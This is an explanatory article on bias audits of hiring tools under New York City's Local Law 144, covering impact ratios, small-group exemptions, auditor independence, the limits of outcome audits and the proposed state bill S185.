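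The exemption is also a poor guide to reliability, which depends mainly on the number of people in a group, not their share of the total. One of DCWP's sample audits has 168 people in its combined categories, including four Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4 per cent, so the auditor must include them. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, their rate would have been 100 per cent, and the ratio for Asian women would have fallen from 0.33 to 0.25 without any change in Asian women's scores. Eightfold's audit, by contrast, included 46,422 Pacific Islanders, enough for a reliable rate. Eightfold published their ratio, but could have left it out because they were only 0.3 per cent of candidates whose race was known.

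Small groups also cause confusion about which group to use as the benchmark for the others. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54 per cent of audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Most of these audits came from DCI Consulting Group, whose way of aggregating data sometimes made a different group the benchmark. In another audit, the auditor seems to have chosen the benchmark only from groups above 2 per cent and then published a ratio for a smaller group with a higher rate.

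Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want New York City to abolish the 2 per cent rule. They work at Eticas.ai, which sells auditing software. They argue that the rule excludes groups that the law should protect, and that these are often the most vulnerable to algorithmic bias. According to the census figures they cite, the rule could exclude Native Americans, who make up about 0.2 per cent of the city's population, and Pacific Islanders, who make up about 0.04 per cent.

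The objection is fair, but dropping the rule would not produce useful ratios for these groups. If applicants matched the city's population, a pool of 10,000 would include about four Pacific Islanders. Pooling data from several employers or years would help. But Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also want to limit audits to the past 12 months and to hiring relevant to New York City, which would make small groups even smaller. These limits are reasonable because old or distant records may not reflect how the tool works in the city now. An auditor could publish recent local results as the main finding and use a longer period only for groups with too little recent local data.

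### Sex and race combined

The law requires combined categories of sex and race because a disparity can cancel out when the two are reported separately.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Black | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both races | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Men and women have the same selection rate, 50 per cent, and so do white and Black applicants, so the ratios for sex and race taken separately are all 1.00. But white women and Black men have a selection rate of 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for white men and Black women, a ratio of 0.67.

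Eightfold's results contain a milder case. Hispanic candidates had the highest scoring rate overall and Asian candidates the lowest, but among men the rate was higher for Asian candidates (64.1 per cent) than for Hispanic candidates (62.9 per cent). Hispanic women accounted for the high overall Hispanic rate.

Combining categories also makes the groups smaller. In DCWP's other sample audit, Pacific Islanders are 119 of 2,584 applicants, or 4.6 per cent, so the auditor must report their ratio. But Pacific Islander women are only 32 of the 2,571 applicants in the combined table, or 1.2 per cent, so the auditor may leave out their ratio. The only ratio below 0.80 in that table is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, and because the group is under 2 per cent of applicants, the auditor could also have excluded its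 ratio.

### An audit from May 2026

The accounting firm PwC (2026) published an audit summary that raises most of these problems. PwC does not concede that its tool is an AEDT, but it commissioned an audit, which an independent auditor completed on 21 May 2026. PwC had not yet started using the tool, so it supplied 95,715 application records from the previous ten months. It calls these records "historic data", but DCWP uses "historical data" only for records from actual use of the tool, so they appear to be test data under the rules. PwC doesn't explain whether the new tool or its existing process decided which applications passed.

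The auditor removed applications that were incomplete or flagged for manual review, and those from people of unknown sex or race. The rules require a separate count of the unknowns, but PwC doesn't give one. PwC also had no data for Pacific Islanders or Native Americans. The combined table has a row for men of two or more races but none for women. Subtracting the men from the total for that racial group leaves at most 1,435 women, or 1.7 per cent of applicants of known race, so the auditor probably used the 2 per cent exemption. If so, the summary should have given the reason for leaving the women out, their number and their selection rate. The same subtraction puts their rate at about 86 per cent, close to the highest in the table, so the omission doesn't seem to hide a disparity.

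The lowest ratio by race was 0.81, for Asian applicants. The tool or process passed 70.3 per cent of them, compared with 86.2 per cent of white applicants. With 41,715 Asian and 24,464 white applicants, z is about 46, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. The ratio is only just above the four-fifths threshold, and the race figures leave out 12,357 of the original records, for all the reasons PwC lists combined. If about 800 of those were rejected Asian applicants and the other groups' rates stayed the same, including them would bring the ratio below 0.80.

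## Choosing an independent auditor and testing what outcome figures leave out

The auditor decides how to treat missing data and small groups, so the result of an audit depends partly on who conducts it. DCWP doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. Its rules call for someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" and exclude anyone who:

- is or ever was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
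- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with the vendor or with an employer that uses or plans to use the tool;
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of those companies at any point during the audit.

An engineer who helped build a tool can therefore never audit it. But the limits on employment and financial interests apply only during the audit, so someone who left the vendor's accounts department the day before it began might qualify.

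According to Holistic AI, DCWP's first draft left some employers unsure whether an employee who had not worked on the tool could audit it. The revised draft of December 2022 made clear that the auditor must come from outside the company. A vendor can't audit its own tool either, but it may hire an independent auditor.

The rules let the audited company choose and pay the auditor. Hilliard and colleagues note that the vendor often arranges the audit and may pay for it, although the employer would face any fine. A vendor that wants to show its customers good ratios can choose who calculates them, and can switch auditors the following year. An employer that relies on a vendor's audit should ask who paid for it, what else the auditor sells to the vendor, and who selected the records.

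Auditors don't need any qualification. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* recommends choosing someone who knows the law on employee selection, the statistics of adverse impact, and how to validate a test. The firm adds that knowledge of machine learning has "no meaningful relevance" to these audits. DCI sells audits and employs the kind of psychologists it recommends. It also conducted most of the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found impossible ratios above 1. Its view on machine learning is reasonable, though, because the required audit consists of counting and dividing. An auditor who wants to know how a tool arrived at its scores also needs computer science skills.

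### What auditors told researchers

Auditors disagree about what their job is. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues invited 42 experts and practitioners involved with Local Law 144 and interviewed 16 of them by video between July and December 2023. Two researchers coded each transcript by theme. Some auditors with published audits declined to take part. Some of the researchers had commented on DCWP's draft rules through civil society organisations, so they already had views about the law.

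The interviewees offered four services, sometimes in combination. Some prepared companies for an audit, for example by organising their data. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Others advised on reducing disparities, and a few certified that another firm had conducted its audit properly.

Some interviewees saw no conflict between auditing a client and advising it. Two thought an auditor should only assess, and declined to call themselves auditors because they also sold advice, which they said paid better. Two pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Local Law 144 has no equivalent. But one auditor had to work closely with clients on their data before a good audit was possible.

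An auditor's help seems harmless if it only involves getting the records in order. Advice on changing the tool is more of a problem, because an auditor who recommends a fix one year has a reason to conclude the next year that it worked. An auditor who helps make the fix may even have been "involved in developing" the tool, which would disqualify them permanently.

Interviewees also described practices that the final rules forbid. Some employers had conducted early audits in-house, reasoning that another department was independent enough. Some auditors inferred applicants' sex or race from their names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women, as in the national population. The sixteen interviews can't show how common these practices were.

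An auditor can meet every test of independence and still depend on the company for data. One interviewee said that DCWP gives so little guidance on sampling that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". A client or vendor that supplies the records could do the same. The same interviewee said that getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to an audit, and others said that non-disclosure agreements had kept data from them. Groves and colleagues recommend professional standards for auditors and an oversight body like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

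Holistic AI's *NYC Local Law 144*, the current product page for its auditing platform, says clients "may still need a third-party auditor to sign off". An employer that runs the software itself would still need an independent audit, so "may" understates the requirement.

### Equal ratios from unequal treatment

Gulley and her co-authors' central criticism of Local Law 144 is that it requires only an outcome audit, which examines a tool's outputs. Equal outputs don't prove that the tool treated applicants fairly, even if every auditor is impartial and skilled.

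Their main example is a developer who corrects the results by group. A video-interview tool might have a pass mark of 60, which 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women reach, giving an impact ratio for women of 0.70. If the developer adds five points to every woman's score and another 13 women pass, the ratio rises to 0.96. An auditor who receives only the final scores will calculate 0.96 and see nothing wrong.

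This adjustment is illegal under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which prohibits employers from altering test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley point out in *The argument for holistic AI audits* that an outcome audit will raise no concern if the adjustment balances the outcomes.

The law is less clear when a developer changes the data used to train a tool. Hilliard and colleagues describe a technique called massaging, which Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy proposed in 2009. A developer might train a hiring model on past applications that recruiters labelled "recommended" or "not recommended". If the recruiters recommended 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the developer could relabel ten of the recommended men as "not recommended" and ten of the other women as "recommended", so that each group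 has 50 recommendations. A model trained on the altered records should favour men less. It can apply the same formula to every new applicant, without adjusting anyone's score by sex.

Hilliard and colleagues write only that the legality of massaging, or changing training labels, "could be questioned" and that it might raise concerns about disparate treatment. Their caution makes sense, because the developer changes the training examples rather than the applicants' results. However, they blur this distinction by calling massaging a post-processing method, which they define as adjusting a model's outputs, when it fits their definition of pre-processing. The legal risk has probably grown since they wrote, because the Office of Legal Counsel objected in a 2026 opinion to changes meant to alter the racial balance of results.

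An auditor with access to the tool could look for both practices. The auditor could check for a score adjustment by submitting the same application twice, changing only the recorded sex, and seeing whether the score changes. This test would probably miss altered labels, because the finished model may not use sex as an input. The auditor would have to compare the training data with the recruiters' original decisions to find altered labels.

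Neither the article nor the OECD post names an employer or vendor that has hidden a disparity this way. An outcome audit could miss the practice, but nobody knows how often it occurs.

### Age and disability

The required figures cover only sex and race or ethnicity. Hilliard and colleagues describe iTutorGroup, a group of English-tutoring companies that paid $365,000 to settle a lawsuit by the EEOC. Its application software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Ratios by sex and race could easily have looked normal despite these rejections. If staff had set the age limits by hand, the software might not have counted as an AEDT, because no computer had worked out the criteria.

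Hilliard and colleagues cite research that older adults are less confident with technology and take a more formal approach to video interviews, either of which could affect their scores. An applicant with a disability may be unable to use the interface and so never receive a score.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Workday denies it. The figures New York City requires would be relevant only to the race claim.

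DCWP's requirements are minimums, so an auditor may add ratios by age if the employer has the data. Ratios are less useful for disability because many applicants don't disclose their disabilities, and a single rate would combine very different conditions. An employer would probably learn more by having disabled people try the assessment.

### Whether the tool predicts job performance

A tool that selected applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample but would be useless for finding good employees. To learn whether a tool works equally well for each group, an auditor has to compare its outputs with evidence of who can do the job. Hilliard and colleagues discuss two relevant concepts, equalised odds from computer science and predictive bias from occupational psychology.

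Equalised odds requires two rates to be the same for every group:

- True positive rate = qualified applicants whom the tool selects ÷ all qualified applicants
- False positive rate = unqualified applicants whom the tool selects ÷ all unqualified applicants

The tool in this table has an impact ratio of 1.00 but fails the test.

| | Qualified applicants selected | Unqualified applicants selected | Selection rate |
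|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50% |
| Women | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 50% |

The tool is fairly good at identifying qualified men, but it does no better than random selection at identifying qualified women. A qualified woman has a 50 per cent chance of selection, compared with 80 per cent for a qualified man.

A tool can also satisfy equalised odds but have a low impact ratio. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified. A tool with the men's rates from the table for both sexes would select 56 men and 44 women, giving an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

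Predictive bias concerns the relationship between scores and later performance. It occurs when a single regression line, the line that best predicts performance from scores, doesn't fit every group. People of equal ability can then receive different predictions. The usual way to check is to fit this equation to data on employees:

performance = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group)

For example, "group" could be 0 for men and 1 for women. If c and d are both close to zero, one line fits both sexes. If d is close to zero but c is positive, women perform better than men with the same score, so the tool underrates women. If d is not close to zero, an extra point on the test predicts a different gain in performance for women than for men.

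Both tests need data that Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to collect. Testing for equalised odds requires a judgement of whether each applicant was qualified, including those the employer rejected. Testing for predictive bias requires performance records and assessment scores for people in each group. Employers normally have performance records only for people they hired, and supervisors' ratings may be biased. A vendor can give the assessment to existing employees whose performance is known, but these employees may differ from applicants.

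This evidence can also help an employer in court. Hall explains in *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* that New York State amended its Human Rights Law in December 2025 to expressly recognise disparate-impact claims, and that data from a bias audit could support such a claim. As under federal law, the employer's defence would depend on showing that the tool is job-related, which a Local Law 144 audit doesn't test.

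### A wider audit

Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley divide a fuller audit into four stages:

1. **Triage.** The auditor identifies the system's risks, the context in which the company uses it, and the quality of its documentation.
2. **Assessment.** The auditor compares outcomes by group, checks whether the model's inputs correlate with protected characteristics, and examines the training data for bias and gaps. Interviews or documents can show how developers collected the data, chose the inputs and made the system accessible.
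3. **Mitigation.** The company deals with the causes of any problem, for example by removing an input or retraining the model on a more balanced sample.
4. **Assurance.** The auditor declares that the system conforms to set standards and establishes what monitoring should follow.

An assessment of Amazon's résumé screener could have found that most of its training data came from men and that it penalised the word "women's".

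Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley want audits to combine technical checks on the system with governance checks on the company's procedures. They contrast Local Law 144 with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of how the largest online platforms and search engines manage risk. An auditor who never tested the system's outputs might not notice if a platform's careful procedures didn't work. The combined audit is most useful when the auditor has "white-box" access, meaning information about how developers selected, built and tested the model.

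Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley list transforming biased training data as a possible remedy at the mitigation stage, but the 2024 article questions the legality of one way of doing this, called massaging. A company should get legal advice before it adopts such a remedy, and it is safer if someone other than the auditor who will later sign the assurance designs it.

### New York's S7623

Hilliard and colleagues cite S7623, a bill introduced in the New York State Senate in August 2023, as an example of a law requiring a wider audit. That requirement was added later. The original text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2023), defined a bias audit much as New York City does.

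The bill has not become law. Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal introduced a successor, S185, in January 2025, and it went back to the Labor Committee with amendments that April. Open States, a website that tracks state legislation, lists both bills as *Relates to restricting the use of electronic monitoring and automated employment decision tools* and shows no vote on either. The 2025–26 session has since ended, according to *New York Legislation Watch*, a law firm's bulletin, so supporters would have to introduce the bill again in 2027.

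The table compares the city's law with S185, or the New York State Senate's *Bossware and Oppressive Technology Act* (2025).

| | Local Law 144 | S185 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups covered | Sex, race/ethnicity and the two combined | Every class that state employment discrimination law protects, including age and disability |
| What the auditor examines | Outputs | Outputs, inputs, modelling techniques, scientific validity, training data and accessibility |
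| Auditor's past ties | Past work on the tool disqualifies permanently; past jobs and financial interests don't | All three disqualify for five years |
| After a finding of disparate impact | No action required | The employer must stop using the tool until it takes reasonable steps to remedy the problem |
| Publication | Employer's website | Public state registry, in full or in summary |

S185 is mostly stricter about auditors than the city's rules, but it would let a developer audit a tool six years after working on it, which the city forbids. It would also prohibit employers from using such tools to predict a candidate's behaviour, personality or "other characteristic". Read literally, that would ban many of the tools the audit is meant to examine.

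Hilliard and colleagues worry that employers would be less willing to comply with S7623 than with Local Law 144, because they would have to hand over details of the model, its features and its training data. The bill they examined had no protection for trade secrets, and some legal scholars doubt that every part of an AI model would qualify as one. Hilliard and colleagues suggest copying the Digital Services Act's rule that binds auditors and the European Commission to professional secrecy. Interviews by Groves and colleagues lend some support to their prediction about compliance, since vendors had resisted supplying data even for the simpler audit under Local Law 144, partly to protect proprietary systems.

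S185 would allow a summary in its registry, which might reduce the risk of exposing secrets. But the bill would also require employers who use a tool's output in a decision about an employee to give that employee a copy of the latest assessment.

### The case for a narrow audit

A narrow audit should cost less, because the auditor needs only a table of outcomes and a few calculations. It is also practical for an employer that licenses a tool, which may have no right to see the model or its training data but can usually obtain its own applicants' results. When every auditor uses the same formula, readers can compare tools more easily and check the arithmetic themselves.

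A wider audit relies much more on the auditor's judgement, such as whether an input is a proxy for race or whether a test is scientifically valid. Without professional standards, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool, and a vendor could hire the more lenient one. Auditors can also use impact ratios to find a disparity they missed when examining the code and documents, because they can measure a disparity without knowing its cause.

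An employer could have the ratios calculated each year, as New York City requires, and pay for a deeper examination before it adopts a tool or after the vendor retrains the model. It should also investigate when a ratio is low, or when one improves sharply and the vendor can't explain why.
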